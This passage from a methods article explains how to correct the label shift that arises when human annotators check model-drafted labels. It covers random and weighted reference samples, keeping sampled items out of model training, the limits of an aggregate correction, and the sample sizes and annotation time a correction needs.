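| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The corrected estimate was the most accurate on misinformation. On toxicity, the model's labels were so poor that they added almost nothing to the 100 reference labels, but the correction kept them from making the estimate worse.

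On the emotion task, the model's labels gave a more accurate estimate without the correction, because their bias averaged only 2 points, less than the random error that a sample of 100 introduced. In the headline example, the correction's standard error is about 1.4 points, so if drafts had shifted the rate by less than that, the uncorrected 30% would be closer on average. But the team can't know this in advance, and uncorrected figures look more precise than they are. On the emotion task, their 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the corrected estimate.

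### Conditions for a valid correction

The team must choose the sample at random, because items that annotators rejected, flagged as difficult or happened to reach first may have a different average shift from the rest. Even a random sample can become unrepresentative if the people labeling from scratch skip the confusing headlines, since drafts may have the most influence on those. Song and colleagues warn that when an item's chance of getting a label depends on the missing answer, every method they tested is biased, including using the unassisted labels alone.

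The team can sample items at different rates, as long as it knows the rates and none is zero. Suppose it expects most of the mistakes to be among the 3,000 headlines that checkers put in Technology, so it samples 10% of those (300) and 3% of the other 7,000 (210). People labeling from scratch move 78 of the 300 out of Technology and 6 of the 210 into it. Each of the 78 represents 10 headlines (1/0.10), and each of the 6 represents about 33 (1/0.03). In the full dataset, then, about 780 headlines should leave Technology and 200 should enter it, which gives a corrected rate of 24.2%. If the team ignored the sampling rates, it would calculate a shift of 72 out of 510, or 14 points, and a corrected rate of 16%. With the correct weights, sampling at unequal rates reduces the margin of error to about 2.2 points with almost the same number of labels, because the team checks more of the headlines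 whose labels often change.

The people who label the sample must not see the drafts or the checked labels, or the correction will be too small.

The team must also keep the sampled labels out of the drafting model's training data. Otherwise, the model would draft unusually good labels for those items, and checkers would have few mistakes to accept. The team would then measure almost no shift, even though the drafts for the other items would be no better. The test tweets in the German study had this problem, and teams that retrain their model as labels come in could easily repeat it. Song and colleagues call it "double-dipping" and found that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. One solution is to split the sample into parts and draft labels for each part with a model trained only on the other parts, but annotators then have to check those drafts.

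### What the correction can't fix

The correction changes the total but not the individual labels. The team in the example knows that about 2,400 headlines belong in Technology, not 3,000, but not which ones to move. Removing the 600 least certain ones wouldn't fix the labels, because the sample suggests that about 800 should leave and 200 should enter. The corrected total is enough for a researcher who wants to know how often newspapers write about technology, but it won't help a reader who opens the Technology page and finds a story about share prices. A model trained on the checked labels would still learn from the wrong ones.

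A correction for the whole dataset may also be wrong for parts of it. If one newspaper published a tenth of the headlines, about 50 of the 500 sampled headlines will be from that paper, and the margin for its corrected rate is nearly 9 points. A researcher who wants to compare newspapers needs a larger sample from each.

The corrected rate is also an estimate of the rate unaided annotators would have produced, including their mistakes. In the German study, students who saw the fixed model's suggestions came closer to the experts' share of "Unrelated" tweets than unassisted students did. Correcting the assisted students' share to match the unassisted students' share would have moved it further from the experts'. The model was trained on expert labels, so its suggestions may have passed on some of the experts' understanding of the guidelines.

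A team that wants to know what experts would say should therefore have experts label the sample without drafts. Experts cost more per item, but the team needs only a few hundred of their labels. Egami and colleagues also caution that the result depends on the accuracy of the reference labels. If unaided people tend to miss something, such as a supporting sentence at the end of a long passage, the correction will bring those errors back into the total.

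### How large a sample, and at what cost?

A small sample can miss a real shift. For an 80% chance of detecting one at the usual 5% significance level, the shift must be at least about

2.8 × √(share of labels that change / number of items sampled)

The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. The next table applies this to the 10,000 headlines, assuming that 10% of labels change and that an unassisted label takes 30 seconds. The last column shows the extra time per headline, averaged over all 10,000.

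| Headlines sampled | Smallest shift likely to be detected | Margin of the corrected rate | Extra time per headline |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 8.9 points | 6.1 points | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 2.7 points | 1.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 1.9 points | 3 seconds |
| 2,000 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points | 6 seconds |

A team needs four times as many labels to halve the margin of error. The figures for the largest samples are slightly conservative because they don't account for how much of the dataset those samples cover.

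Comparing checked drafts with labels made from scratch takes far fewer headlines if every headline gets both labels. Detecting a difference between 31% and 27% would then take about 500 headlines. If one group checked drafts and another labeled different headlines from scratch, each group would need about 2,000.

The margins in the table are also correct only if it makes no difference who labels the sample. Suppose unaided annotators differ in how readily they choose Technology, and their personal rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. If five people label 100 headlines each, these differences raise the margin from 2.7 to about 4.4 points. If 20 people label 25 each, the margin is about 3.2 points. Both arrangements produce 500 labels at the same cost, so it is better to spread the sample over many people.

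A small pilot can supply the numbers needed for planning. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues need only the rate at which unaided annotators say yes and two measures of how well checkers agree with them. For the headlines, unaided annotators chose Technology 25% of the time. Checkers also chose it for 92% of those headlines and left it off 89% of the rest.

The average time added per item is the share of items sampled multiplied by the time to label one from scratch. Sampling 5% of the headlines at 30 seconds each adds 1.5 seconds per headline, or just over four hours in total. The margin of error depends mainly on the number of headlines sampled, not on their share of the dataset. With 100,000 headlines, a sample of 500 would still give a margin of about 2.7 percentage points but add only 0.15 seconds per headline.

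To see whether drafts still save time, the team can add the time spent on unassisted items, averaged over all items, to the average time for checking and fixing. The annotator who averaged 8 seconds per box with drafts, instead of 30 without, would average 9.5 with a 5% unassisted sample, which is still more than three times as fast. But drafts saved only 7 of the 54 seconds it took to choose a topic for a long article. A 5% sample would use up 2.7 of those 7 seconds, and a sample of about 13% would use up all 7.
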